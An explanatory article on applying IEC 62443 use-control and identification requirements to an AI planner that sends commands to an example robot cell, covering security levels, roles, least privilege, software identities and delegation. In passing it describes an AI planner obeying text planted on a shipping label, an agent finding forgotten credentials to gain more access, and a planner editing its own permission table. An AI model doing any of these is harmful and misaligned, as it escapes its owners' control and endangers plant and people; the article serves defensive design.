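# Limiting an AI planner's robot commands with the use control requirements of IEC 62443

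## The standard, the planner and the example robot cell

IEC 62443 is the main international series of cybersecurity standards for industrial automation and control systems, which include the hardware, software, people and policies that run an industrial process. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop it together. Each sells its own printing with the same technical content, according to ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide*. The series adapts ordinary IT security to plants where losing control of a machine can be worse than losing data. Office IT security measures often have the potential to cause a loss of essential services, including emergency procedures. ISA's *Security for industrial automation and control systems, Part 4-2* (2018), the American printing of the part on components, says that security measures should not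 have that potential.

An AI planner is software that turns a goal such as "empty this pallet" into robot commands, but does not run the motors itself. It is built on a language model or a vision-language model (one that also takes images). An engineer can read a conventional robot program beforehand and list every command it will ever send. A planner, however, composes its commands while the robot is working, and the same goal may produce different commands on different days. In *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, presented to a workshop on AI in manufacturing, the secretary of the IEC committee behind the IEC 62443 series described systems whose outputs can change even when the inputs stay the same (Belliardi, 2026). Belliardi's personal view was that AI in manufacturing still has to meet the current security and safety standards.

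Use control is the IEC 62443 requirement that applies most directly to a planner. Every authenticated user, including software, may do only what someone has authorized it to do.

### Suppliers, integrators and owners

The series divides the work among three parties. The product supplier makes the hardware or software. The system integrator combines the components into a working system. The asset owner is the person or company responsible for the finished system, and in part 4-2 the term also includes whoever operates it. For a robot cell, these would typically be the robot manufacturer, the engineering firm that installs the cell, and the warehouse that uses it. A factory that builds its own cell is both integrator and owner.

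Part 3-3 sets requirements for a whole control system, and part 4-2 breaks them down for individual components. A system requirement (SR) in part 3-3 has a matching component requirement (CR) with the same number in part 4-2, so SR 2.1 and CR 2.1 both deal with enforcing authorizations. Many requirements also have requirement enhancements (REs), numbered additions that apply from a given security level upward. Other parts cover the owner's security program (2-1), the integrator's services (2-4), the division of a plant into security zones (3-2) and the supplier's development process (4-1).

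Parts 3-3 and 4-2 both specify capabilities. A robot controller satisfies CR 2.1 if it can hold users to their permissions. ISA leaves it to asset owners and system integrators to decide which permissions an operator, a maintenance laptop or a planner should have, and they must assign privileges to each user. A certified controller could therefore still let a planner do anything if the integrator logged the planner in as an administrator.

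When a product falls short of what the integrator needs, the standard allows a compensating countermeasure, which is an outside measure that fills the gap. In one of ISA's examples, a programmable logic controller (PLC, the usual industrial control computer) cannot provide the access control an owner wants, so the supplier puts a firewall in front of it and sells the two as one system. A command gateway, a separate program or device that checks a planner's commands before they reach the robot, applies the same idea to a robot cell.

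### Seven requirements and four levels

Everything in parts 3-3 and 4-2 hangs from seven foundational requirements (FRs). The one-line versions here condense the explanations in CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to part 4-2 from the European electrotechnical standards body:

1. Identification and authentication control: reliably establish who or what is trying to get access.
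2. Use control: hold each authenticated user to its privileges and monitor how it uses them.
3. System integrity: protect against unauthorized manipulation or modification.
4. Data confidentiality: keep information from unauthorized readers, in transit and in storage.
5. Restricted data flow: divide networks into segments and limit unnecessary traffic between them.
6. Timely response to events: notify the right people of a violation, supply the evidence and correct the problem.
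7. Resource availability: keep essential functions running when something degrades or blocks them.

Use control (FR2) depends on identification and authentication control (FR1). If the planner and the night-shift operator share a login, the controller cannot give them different permissions.

Each foundational requirement has four security levels (SLs), and each level above the first describes a more capable adversary. The levels for use control are as follows.

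| Level | Protection against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental misuse | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Deliberate circumvention | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Deliberate circumvention | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Deliberate circumvention | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

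The scale also includes SL 0, which means no requirements. The integrator and owner use a risk assessment to set a target level (SL-T) for each zone of the plant. A product has a capability level (SL-C), and the installed system has an achieved level (SL-A), which may be lower than its products would allow. A product can have different levels for different foundational requirements, so "an SL 3 controller" is incomplete without stating which of the seven requirements the level applies to.

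An AI planner doesn't fit this scale well. A planner that misjudges a box and sends the wrong command has no motivation, so the closest match is the coincidental misuse of SL 1. But if an outsider can put text where the planner will read it, such as on a shipping label, the planner may follow that text, and the relevant skill and resources are then the outsider's. An integrator who sets the target level by asking how hostile the planner is will probably set it too low.

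### Users, roles and privileges

Part 4-2 repeatedly uses the phrase "users (humans, software processes or devices)", though it has no separate definition of "user". The planner is a software process, so the use control requirements apply to it without any new wording for AI. The person who types in the goal is a different user, with different privileges.

IADC's *Risk Mitigation Controls*, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces the definition of "privilege" from an older ISA text of 2007 as an "authorization or set of authorizations to perform specific functions". Its examples are acknowledging alarms, changing setpoints (target values such as a temperature) and modifying control algorithms. The rough equivalents on a robot would be clearing a fault, changing a speed and replacing the program. These actions carry very different risks, so a single permission to "use the robot" is too coarse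 to be much help.

A role, in part 4-2, is a "set of connected behaviors, privileges and obligations" that an administrator may assign to a user or a group of users. The administrator can define an "operator" role once instead of giving thirty operators the same twelve privileges one at a time. A planner seems to do an operator's job, but reusing the operator role for it can cause problems, because that role usually assumes a person standing at the cell who can see what is happening, and it may include functions that the planner never needs. Belliardi also notes the difficulty that AI agents can change roles. A planner that unloads boxes and then diagnoses a gripper fault is doing two jobs under one account, unless the integrator has separated them.

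Least privilege is the principle that users should have "the fewest privileges consistent with their assigned duties and functions". A valve controller's duties are obvious, but a planner's selling point is that it can handle goals nobody wrote down in advance. The integrator therefore has to define the planner's duties before applying the principle. Defining them as "Move boxes from the pallet to the conveyor" excludes a great deal that "Operate the robot as needed" would allow.

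The 2019 edition also requires components to offer permissions that are fine-grained enough, and map to roles flexibly enough, to support least privilege (the draft European amendment deletes this clause but keeps the definition). The granularity required depends on the type of device, and the supplier's documentation should state it. Some controllers may offer only two or three fixed roles. The integrator then can't allow one command and block another on the controller itself and has to do it somewhere else, which is the main practical reason for a gateway.

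### From the planner to the motors

The worked examples all use the same robot cell. The cell and its numbers are invented. A six-axis arm, whose six joints let the gripper reach a box from almost any angle, moves boxes weighing up to 12 kg from a pallet to a conveyor. The planner runs on an industrial PC and controls the arm through an interface of 24 commands, only some of which it needs for this job.

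An operator enters the goal. The planner then takes a camera image, chooses a box and issues a command to move the gripper above it, with a position and a speed as arguments. The command gateway checks this command against the permission table, which lists the commands, settings and operating modes that the planner may use and the limits that apply to them. The gateway either refuses the command or forwards it to the robot controller, which works out how each of the six joints has to move and drives the motors, correcting many times a second. The planner receives the result and issues its next command.

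The safety controller is the separate, safety-rated part of the robot system that operates alongside this chain to protect people from injury. It is connected to emergency-stop buttons and protective sensors, and it stops or limits motion regardless of what the other software commands. It does not check who sent a command or whether the sender had permission, so a planner that drops every box next to the conveyor at a moderate speed may never trigger it. Part 4-2 counts safety functions among the essential functions that a control system must maintain, along with the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. The gateway must therefore never be placed between an emergency stop and the motors.

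Some requirements in part 4-2 differ among its four component types, so an assessor will want to know the type of each link. The planner is a software application, and the industrial PC it runs on is a host device, a general-purpose computer with an operating system. The robot controller and the safety controller are embedded devices, special-purpose equipment that directly monitors or controls a process. The gateway's type depends on how the integrator builds it. A program on its own computer is a software application on a host device, while a network box that restricts traffic is a network device. A product that fits several types has to meet the requirements for all of them. Part 4-2 lists mobile robots as an example of mobile devices, but a fixed arm does not meet that definition.

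### Editions in force in December 2026

The current text of part 3-3 is still IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), with corrections from April 2014. Part 4-2 became an IEC standard in 2019, after ISA approved its own version in August 2018. Both texts are older than the planners that integrators now want to apply them to.

Two revisions are under way, and the first is international. In May 2026, Belliardi listed second editions of both parts as in progress. The certification company exida, in *The CRA Timeline* (2026), expects the second edition of part 4-2 and a harmonized European version to arrive between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2028.

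The second revision is European, prompted by the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements. The Act's reporting duties for vulnerabilities began on 11 September 2026, and enforcement of the rest starts on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers can show compliance by following harmonized standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, regulators presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

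CEN-CENELEC (2025) described the plan to adapt the IEC 62443 requirements to the Act in September 2025, when the number of the companion amendment to part 4-1 still included the year 2026. That date now looks optimistic, at least for part 4-2. CENELEC's draft amendment to that part was open for comment from early 2026 until 5 June. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 8 August 2027. Part 3-3 is further behind, or at least harder to follow. CENELEC approved an amendment project for it in June 2024, according to CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019/prAA*, but in November 2026 IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* still described the part's regulatory status as unclear.

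Publication may not bring the legal benefit either. The draft's stated purpose is to be available for citation under the Act, and DIN's *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, the German project record opened in July 2026, gives the same purpose. IBF Solutions, a consultancy that followed the standards bodies' webinars, thinks parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 are unlikely to be cited, even with the amendments. It expects the presumption to come from narrower product standards, including a prEN 50770 series for firewalls, routers and similar industrial products that draws heavily on IEC 62443. This is one firm's view of a discussion that is still changing, and the European Commission extended the deadlines for many of these standards on 10 November 2026. An integrator writing a contract for a robot cell in December 2026 should cite the 2013 and 2019 editions by year.

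## What use control requires for software at each security level

Requirement 2.1, authorization enforcement, is the core of use control. The system version (SR 2.1) and the component version (CR 2.1) each have a base text and four enhancements, and the security level determines how many enhancements a system or product must meet. The step from SL 1 to SL 2 matters most for a planner, because at SL 1 a robot cell can comply with part 3-3 without limiting what software may do.

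### The base requirement

The base text of SR 2.1 requires the ability to enforce "authorisations assigned to all human users", according to The Art of Service's *IEC 62443 62443-3-3-FR2-SR-2-1*, a third-party transcription. This is meant to support least privilege and segregation of duties, which means splitting a sensitive job so that no single user can complete it. In a robot cell, one engineer might edit a program and a second might have to release it.

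The component version is worded differently and does not use the word "human". ISA requires each component to have an enforcement mechanism "for all identified and authenticated users based on their assigned responsibilities".

ISA's guidance on CR 2.1 describes a two-step check. The system verifies who the user is and then whether its policy permits the operation. Under a role-based policy, it looks up the user's roles and the privileges of those roles, then executes or rejects the operation accordingly. If the planner in the example cell has a role that includes moving the gripper but not loading programs, the controller executes a gripper command from the planner's account and rejects an attempt to load a program.

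The guidance also mentions identity-based and rule-based policies. An identity-based policy attaches permissions to one account. A rule-based policy makes them depend on a condition, for example that nobody may load a program while the arm is running automatically. ISA does not prefer any of the three, and a cell can combine them. Privileges may also vary with the time, the location and the means of access, so a planner could have fewer privileges when it connects from outside the plant. ISA adds that enforcement should not harm the control system's performance, as a permission check would if it delayed the arm before every box.

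### What applies at each level

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 assign the enhancements of requirement 2.1 to the same security levels. The table's last two rows belong to identification and authentication control (FR1), but they are included because a system cannot apply permissions to a planner that it cannot identify.

| Requirement | SL 1 | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 | Does it cover software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
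| SR 2.1 / CR 2.1, base text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | SR 2.1: no. CR 2.1: arguably |
| Enhancement 1: all users | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enhancement 2: mapping of permissions to roles | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through a note in part 4-2 |
| Enhancement 3: supervisor override | – | – | Yes | Yes | Its purpose is to help human operators |
| Enhancement 4: dual approval | – | – | – | Yes | It depends on the action, whoever requests it |
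| SR 1.2 / CR 1.2: identification of software and devices | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SR 1.2 / CR 1.2, enhancement 1: unique identification | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A planner at SL 1

Suppose the owner of the example cell sets a target of SL 1. The planner connects to the robot controller without a login and can send all 24 of the interface's commands, including those unrelated to moving boxes. The night-shift operator has to log in and can only start the arm, stop it and clear faults. This cell can satisfy SR 2.1 because at SL 1 the requirement applies only to the operator.

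SL 1 also does not require the controller to identify the planner as one, because ISA lists CR 1.2 as "Not Selected" at that level. The system requirement, SR 1.2, follows the same pattern. O'Reilly's *Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard*, an appendix to a book on industrial cybersecurity, marks it for only three of the four levels.

For example, *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR2)*, from the industrial drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, covers one of the company's products at SL 1. Its table has an "o" beside all four enhancements of CR 2.1, and the companion table, *Fulfillment of the requirements (FR1)*, has one beside CR 1.2. The symbol probably means that a requirement does not apply, because it also appears beside the requirement on mobile code, which the product does not use. Even for the base text of CR 2.1, SEW-Eurodrive recommends compensating measures at system level. An integrator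 who connects a planner to a product like this should expect to limit the planner from outside the product.

A planner's mistakes are closest to the coincidental misuse that SL 1 is meant to cover, but SR 2.1 does not restrict them at that level. The committee presumably had conventional, predictable software in mind. Because the levels are minimums, an integrator can still add a command gateway to an SL 1 cell, but an assessor who works strictly from part 3-3 has no grounds in SR 2.1 to require one.

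CR 2.1 could be read more strictly, because "all identified and authenticated users" literally includes any software that the component identifies. ISA's guidance supports this reading, since it explains the check for a "user (human, software process or device)" and refers to the identification requirements for both people and software.

The title of enhancement 1, "Authorization enforcement for all users (humans, software processes and devices)", counts against that reading, since it would be odd if the base text already covered all of them. The component requirements also expand on the system requirements, where the base text is plainly about people. The title doesn't settle the matter, because enhancement 1 also introduces least privilege and would have a purpose on either reading.

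Even the stricter reading of "users" does not guarantee limits on the planner at SL 1. It requires a controller that has accounts for software to enforce permissions on them, but a controller without such accounts has no identified software users and passes anyway. A supplier could therefore comply by leaving those accounts out. An integrator who wants these limits at SL 1 should write them into the contract.

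### From SL 2 upward

From SL 2 upward, both parts clearly cover software. Enhancement 1 of CR 2.1 requires enforcement for all users "based on their assigned responsibilities and least privilege". The matching enhancement in part 3-3 applies to all the system's interfaces. A robot controller may have a network interface for the planner, a web page for maintenance and a file-transfer service for programs. If it refuses to load a program from the planner over the network interface but accepts the same file from it over file transfer, it hasn't enforced the planner's permissions.

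A controller can have SL 2 for use control but only SL 1 for identification, in which case it can limit what software does but may be unable to recognize the planner. The integrator should therefore ask for at least SL 2 in both. Below SL 3, however, software may still identify itself as a member of a group, so the planner could share an identity, and therefore permissions, with the warehouse's stock-keeping software.

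*Authorization Enforcement* (2020), from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues techniques for attacking industrial systems, cites both SR 2.1 and CR 2.1 and advises restricting firmware updates, configuration changes and changes of operating mode. A planner that moves boxes needs none of these. For the electric power sector, MITRE also points to IEC 62351, which gives examples of roles, and IEEE 1686, which defines standard permissions for users of substation devices. CR 2.1 has no list of roles and permissions for a robot cell, so the integrator has to write one.

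#### Mapping permissions to roles

Enhancement 2 also starts at SL 2. An authorized role, typically an administrator, must be able to define and change each role's permissions. Without this, the integrator has to accept the roles the supplier built in.

Enhancement 2 requires roles only "for all human users". A note adds that the enhancement "should be applicable to software processes and devices as well", but "should" marks a recommendation in IEC standards, and a requirement would use "shall". A controller can therefore meet enhancement 2 with configurable roles for people and one fixed set of permissions for every software account. Enhancement 1 requires least privilege for the planner at the same security level, so the supplier has to enforce a narrow set of permissions but may not give the integrator a way to define it.

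In a second note, ISA advises against limiting roles to a fixed hierarchy in which each higher role includes everything below it. For example, a system administrator should not necessarily have an operator's privileges. Many products have such a hierarchy, with roles such as viewer, operator, engineer and administrator. Suppose that one command the planner needs, such as setting the weight of the box in the gripper, is available only to engineers. Under a fixed hierarchy, the planner would need the engineer role, which would also let it edit programs. A separate planner role could allow only that setting and a few motion commands.

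CR 2.1 allows a component to provide the mapping "directly or through a compensating security mechanism". A command gateway with its own permission table can serve as that mechanism for the planner, provided that the planner cannot edit the table. A planner that could edit the table could give itself any permission.

#### Override and dual approval

ISA describes supervisor override, which starts at SL 3, as a way for a supervisor to temporarily give an operator more freedom in an emergency, so that the operator can react without logging out and back in with a more privileged account. The override loosens restrictions for a set time or sequence of events, and is not meant for stopping a planner. A planner working in the operator's session might gain the same freedom, which is another reason to keep the two accounts separate.

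Dual approval applies only at SL 4, to actions that can have a "serious impact on the industrial process". ISA's example is a change to a critical process's setpoint. ISA advises against dual approval where people need an immediate response, such as an emergency shutdown. Few robot cells are likely to have a target of SL 4, so an owner who wants two people to approve a planner's riskier actions will usually have to ask for this separately.

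### How fine-grained the permissions must be

Part 4-2 also has a few common component security constraints (CCSCs), which apply alongside all the numbered requirements and have no security level of their own. Under CCSC 3, one or more components must let the system apply the principle of least privilege "when required and appropriate". Each component must offer enough "granularity of permissions and flexibility of mapping those permissions to roles" to support this. The constraint ends, "Individual accountability shall be available when required."

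CCSC 3 isn't tied to a security level, so it also applies to an SL 1 product, and ISA's definition of least privilege explicitly includes software processes. CCSC 3 is therefore probably the best argument in part 4-2 for restricting a planner at SL 1. Its opening condition weakens that argument, because a supplier can reply that least privilege for software is neither required nor appropriate in a simple product.

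CCSC 3 sets no minimum number of permissions or roles, so an assessor has to start from what the planner needs to do. A controller with a single "remote control" permission for both moving the gripper and loading programs cannot grant the planner only what it needs, so it fails the purpose of CCSC 3 for this cell. A controller with separate permissions for motion, programs and settings is much better, though it cannot allow one motion command and block another. That may be enough for the box-unloading job if every motion command is acceptable within the planner's limits. A simple conveyor drive with start, stop and speed commands may need only two or three permissions.

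Permissions can be stricter for some of a component's resources than for others, because ISA expects only some of them to need strong protection. For example, every authenticated user in the cell could have permission to read the joint positions, while only one could load a program.

Part 3-3 has its own clause on least privilege, listed as 4.4 in the contents of IEC (2013). An integrator can therefore raise least privilege at system level even where a component's documentation lacks detail.

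### What the European draft would change

CENELEC's draft amendment of February 2026 would delete CCSC 3 from part 4-2. Least privilege would remain in enhancement 1 of CR 2.1, which applies only from SL 2, so an SL 1 component would no longer have to support it. The new text of CR 2.1 does not replace CCSC 3's sentence on granularity. SR 2.1 would still require an SL 1 system to support least privilege for its human users, possibly with components that are not required to support it.

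The draft also adds instructions for evaluating each requirement. Applicability criteria determine when a requirement applies to a product. A list of evidence, which is only informative, suggests documents for the evaluator to look at. The evaluator uses acceptance criteria to decide whether the product has met the requirement. For CR 2.1, these elements do not cover the same users.

| Element of the draft | Base text | Enhancement 1 | Enhancement 2 |
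|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | All identified and authenticated users | All users, with least privilege | Human users |
| Applicability | Each capability to identify and authenticate human users | Each authentication capability | Same as the base text |
| Suggested evidence | Authorization mechanisms for human users | Authorization mechanisms for humans, software processes and devices | Configuration of human users' roles |
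| Acceptance criterion | Human users | Human users | Human users |

The change to the base text looks deliberate, because the applicability, evidence and acceptance criterion all concern people. It brings CR 2.1 into line with SR 2.1 and means that CR 2.1 effectively does not cover software at SL 1.

Enhancement 1's title, requirement, guidance and suggested evidence all include software, but its acceptance criterion for SL 2 begins with "each identified and authenticated human user". A copying error seems the most likely cause, because the criterion repeats the one for the base text and adds only the words "and least privilege". Other criteria in the draft include software where it matters. The one for mobile code, for example, covers transfers by a "human, software process or device". The draft's introduction to use control also has an outdated reference to clause 4.4 for groups and roles.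 After the renumbering, that clause is about software development.

The error could still leave the limits on software untested. An evaluator testing the example cell's robot controller for SL 2 might log in as an operator and find that the controller refuses to load a program. The evaluator might then find that an engineer's account can load the program but cannot change user accounts. These results would meet the acceptance criterion, but the evaluator would never have connected with the planner's credentials, and the controller might accept all 24 commands from any software that logs in. The supplier could then advertise SL 2 for use control, and the integrator would reasonably assume that someone had tested the limits on software.

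A careful evaluator would probably notice that enhancement 1 covers software accounts but its acceptance criterion doesn't call for testing them. To reach a verdict, an evaluator can either "check", which the draft defines as making a simple comparison, or "examine", which it defines as analyzing with the evaluator's expertise. An evaluator who examines enhancement 1 has good reason to test software accounts, because the requirement covers them. One who only compares the product with the acceptance criterion has no such reason, and a supplier could cite the criterion to object to the extra tests.

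The draft also makes two smaller changes that affect planners. It drops the note that extends enhancement 2 to software, so configurable roles for a planner would no longer be even recommended. ISA's guidance also reserves initiating changes to components, including upgrades and modifications, for "qualified and authorized individuals", which gives an assessor some basis for objecting to a planner that modifies the robot controller. The draft extends this to authorized "humans, software processes and devices" and removes the word "qualified". Both versions are guidance, and neither gives a planner permission to change anything, but under the draft the integrator would have to exclude such changes explicitly instead of pointing to the guidance.

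As of early December 2026, no published text has corrected the criterion. iTeh Standards lists the results of the public enquiry as sent to the responsible committee, so a correction may already be in progress. The first standard to support the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, but it is separate from the amendment and sets out generic principles for many kinds of products. Until a final amendment appears, an integrator who buys a controller evaluated against the draft amendment should ask the supplier whether the evaluator tried forbidden commands from a software account.

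### The other use control requirements

The rest of FR2 covers sessions, devices, code and records. The table gives the levels from part 4-2, which can differ from those in part 3-3.

| Requirement | Levels | Bearing on a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Wireless use control | SL 1–4 | Only if the planner reaches the robot over a wireless link |
| 2.3 Portable and mobile devices | System requirement only | If the robot is mobile, or the planner runs on a laptop or tablet |
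| 2.4 Mobile code | Depends on component type | Yes, if the planner writes programs or scripts for another component |
| 2.5 Session lock | SL 1–4 | Indirect: protects the screen where people enter goals |
| 2.6 Remote session termination | SL 2–4 | Yes, if the planner connects from outside the cell's security zone |
| 2.7 Concurrent session control | SL 3–4 | Yes: limits how many sessions the planner can have open at once |
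| 2.8 Auditable events | SL 1–4 | Yes: records must include the source, which can be a software process |
| 2.9 Audit storage capacity | SL 1–4, with a warning threshold from SL 3 | Indirect: a planner may generate many records |
| 2.10 Response to audit processing failures | SL 1–4 | Indirect: the cell must keep its essential functions if logging fails |
| 2.11 Timestamps | SL 1–4, synchronized from SL 2 | Yes: helps match the planner's commands to the robot's actions |
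| 2.12 Non-repudiation | SL 1–4, for software only at SL 4 | Only at SL 4 |
| 2.13 Physical diagnostic and test interfaces | Depends on component type | No, but an open port on the controller could bypass the gateway |

Session lock applies to components with a human user interface and prevents further access after a period of inactivity. If an operator enters a goal and walks away, the lock keeps a passer-by from entering another one, but it does not require the planner to stop working on the first goal.

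Remote session termination may matter even for a planner in the same building, because ISA defines remote access by the boundary of the security zone, not by physical distance. A planner on a cloud server is remote, and so is one on a computer across the hall if that computer belongs to another zone. From SL 2, the component must be able to end a remote session automatically after a period of inactivity or manually. ISA makes an exception for some sessions that are part of an essential function, so the integrator should avoid a design in which the cell's safety depends on the planner's connection.

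Non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action, has a wider gap for software than authorization does. Up to SL 3, a component with a human user interface only has to be able to determine whether a given person took a particular action. The enhancement that covers software processes applies only at SL 4. A cell can therefore meet SL 3 for use control, with proper limits on the planner, and still provide no way to prove whether the planner or another program sent a damaging command. The audit records under CR 2.8 help only if each program has its own identity.

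Requirement 2.3 has no component version, so whoever builds the system is responsible for meeting it. It does not apply to the fixed arm in the example cell, but it would if the owner mounted the arm on a driving base. The control system would then need to be able to block the mobile robot from connecting, make its authorization depend on the context, and restrict the transfer of code and data to and from it. From SL 3, the control system must also be able to verify that the robot meets a zone's security requirements before letting it connect. A mobile robot that carries its own planner takes the planner into every zone it enters, and the permissions that suited the pallet area may be wrong for the loading dock.

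## Giving the planner its own identity and account

A robot controller cannot give the planner and the night-shift operator different permissions if they share a login. If the operator needs to clear faults and the planner needs to move the gripper, the shared account must allow both, so the planner can clear a fault while nobody is looking at the arm. Similarly, the warehouse's stock-keeping software may only need to read how many boxes the arm has moved, but if it uses the planner's login, it can also move the arm.

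A shared account also makes the planner hard to remove, because an owner who disables the account locks out the operator too. The planner could also lock the operator out by accident during a shift if it kept retrying an old password, because under CR 1.11 a component with a login must be able to block any user, including software, after a set number of failed attempts.

The planner can also end up sharing an account on the industrial PC. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns about AI agents (AI software that takes actions, including planners) that run under a person's local account. Such an agent can impersonate the person and has all of their access. If an engineer starts the planner from their own session, it can probably read any robot password saved there. The planner should run under a separate operating-system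 account that has no access to the engineer's files.

### Requirements for software identities

SR 1.2 requires the control system to identify and authenticate all software processes and devices. CR 1.2 requires each component to be able to "identify itself and authenticate to any other component". A robot controller can satisfy this wording by proving its own identity to the gateway, without checking the planner's identity, although ISA's guidance says that all software should be checked. An SL 2 rating for identification therefore does not prove that a controller can recognize the planner, so the integrator should ask the supplier which software identities the controller can verify.

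Several neighbouring requirements cover the account and its authenticator, which is whatever proves the identity, such as a password or a key.

| Requirement | Levels | What it means for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Identification of software and devices | SL 2–4, unique from SL 3 | The planner can prove which program it is |
| 1.3 Account management | SL 1–4 | The owner can add, disable and remove its account |
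| 1.4 Identifier management | SL 1–4 | Its account has an unambiguous name |
| 1.5 Authenticator management | SL 1–4, hardware protection from SL 3 | The owner can replace its password or key, which the component must protect |
| 1.7 Password strength | SL 1–4, lifetime limits for software only at SL 4 | Below SL 4, its password may never expire |
| 1.9 and 1.14 Public and symmetric keys | SL 2–4, hardware protection from SL 3 | If it uses a key, the other side can check it properly |

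The unambiguous name in requirement 1.4 identifies an account rather than the program using it, so programs may still share an identity at SL 2. ISA allows group identities for cases such as protection devices that act jointly and send messages to the whole group. A planner and a stock-keeping program have no such reason to share an identity.

ISA also accepts physical or logical location as a way to authenticate software, so an older controller without software accounts could recognize the planner by its network address. This method is weak because every program on the planner's PC shares that address and an attacker may be able to copy it. A dedicated cable from the gateway to the controller is better, if the gateway checks the planner's identity.

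Keys are stronger, but only if the integrator keeps them separate. According to ISA's guidance, symmetric keys, where both sides hold the same secret, are secure only if nobody else knows the secret and each program has a different one. Two cells with identical planners therefore need two keys. From SL 3, hardware such as a trusted platform module (a chip that can use a key without releasing it) must protect the key. The chip prevents copying, but another program on the PC might still be able to use the key through the chip, which is one more reason to give the planner its own operating-system account.

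The key should also stay out of any text the model reads or writes. The program around the model can present the key when it connects, so the model never needs to see it. NIST notes that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

### What should hold the identity

The planner consists of several pieces of software, and the integrator has to decide which of them the gateway and controller on the robot side will recognize.

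| Holder of the identity | What the robot side can tell apart | What it cannot tell apart | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model versions | Programs or cells that use the same model | The identity changes |
| Program that runs the model | The planner and other software | One task and the next | The identity stays the same |
| Tool server | Tool servers | The programs that call the server | The identity stays the same |
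| Task session | Individual tasks | Programs, unless the credential names them | The next session can name the new version |

The model is a poor choice to hold the planner's identity because it is a large file of numbers, often on a provider's computers, and does not itself connect to the robot. It also can't reliably protect a secret, because text in its input may reappear in its output. The model's version is still worth attaching to the identity as a label.

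A tool server is a program that lets a model call the robot's commands, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside tools. If the server holds the only robot login, the controller cannot distinguish the planner's commands from those of an engineer's test script that calls the same server. MCP can use OAuth, an authorization standard, to let the server check its callers. The server must then either enforce each caller's permissions or pass the caller's identity to the gateway.

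That leaves the program and the session, and it is best to use both. The program that runs the model fits ISA's term "software process" and should have the lasting account. Each task session can receive a short-lived credential under that account. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that internet standards groups were discussing a similar distinction in November, between a program and one running instance of it.

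Flanagan also raises the case of an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task. The planner might start one to read a damaged label. If the subagent connects with the planner's key, the robot side will identify it as the planner. The subagent doesn't need to move the arm, so the simplest solution is to give it no robot credential and have it return the label's text to the planner.

Session credentials need a service to issue them, and that service can fail. ISA accepts short certificate lifetimes as a substitute for checking for revoked certificates, but warns that they can cause significant operational problems. In the example cell, a failed renewal at 3 a.m. would stop the unloading until someone fixed it. That is tolerable for a planner, but the operator's ability to stop the arm must never depend on the same service, because ISA does not allow identification to hamper local emergency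 actions.

#### When the model changes

A model update can change the planner's behaviour while its account, key and program stay the same. Part 4-2 has no rule for this case. An owner who granted permissions after testing one model has little evidence that the next model will use them equally well.

When the planner changes, a sensible rule is to keep its account and replace its credential. The owner ties each credential to one combination of program, model version and standing instructions. If any of these changes, the owner revokes the credential and issues a new one only after repeating the tests. Keeping the account preserves a continuous record of the planner's actions, and revoking the credential prevents the old version from connecting.

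Enforcing the rule requires a way to detect the change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends cryptographic attestation, in which an agent proves that it is running the expected, unmodified code. For a model stored on the industrial PC, the proof could include a digital fingerprint of the model file. A model in the cloud is harder to verify because the owner usually has to rely on the version name the provider reports, so the contract should fix the version and require notice before the provider changes it.

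### Acting for an operator

An operator who types "empty this pallet" delegates work to the planner, and someone has to decide whose rights apply. When an application runs "in the context of a human user", CR 1.2 allows but does not require that person's identity to accompany the application's own. It does not specify which privileges apply when both identities are present.

Using the planner's own rights creates a problem that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988 in "The Confused Deputy". A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held a file of billing records. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission correctly, but it could not detect that the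 compiler was writing on the user's behalf.

The same thing can happen in the example cell. Suppose the planner is allowed to change the arm's speed setting so that it can slow down for damaged boxes, but engineers are the only staff allowed to change it. An operator who is behind schedule types "run at full speed until the pallet is empty". The planner sends the command from its own account, the controller confirms that the account has permission, and the arm speeds up. The controller would have refused the change if the operator had entered it at their own screen.

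The table shows which commands the planner could send under each of three rules when this operator starts the task.

| Command | Operator's rights | Planner's rights | Only rights both have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear a fault | Yes | No | No |
| Change the speed setting | No | Yes | No |
| Move the gripper to a position | No | Yes | No |

If the planner runs with the operator's rights, it cannot do its job, but it can clear faults without being able to judge them. If an engineer starts the task, the planner can also edit programs. The safest rule is to allow the planner only the rights that it shares with the person who started the task, which prevents the unauthorized speed change. However, operators don't normally have permission to send the gripper to a position. Applied literally, the rule therefore blocks every gripper movement when an operator starts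 the task, and the planner can only stop the arm.

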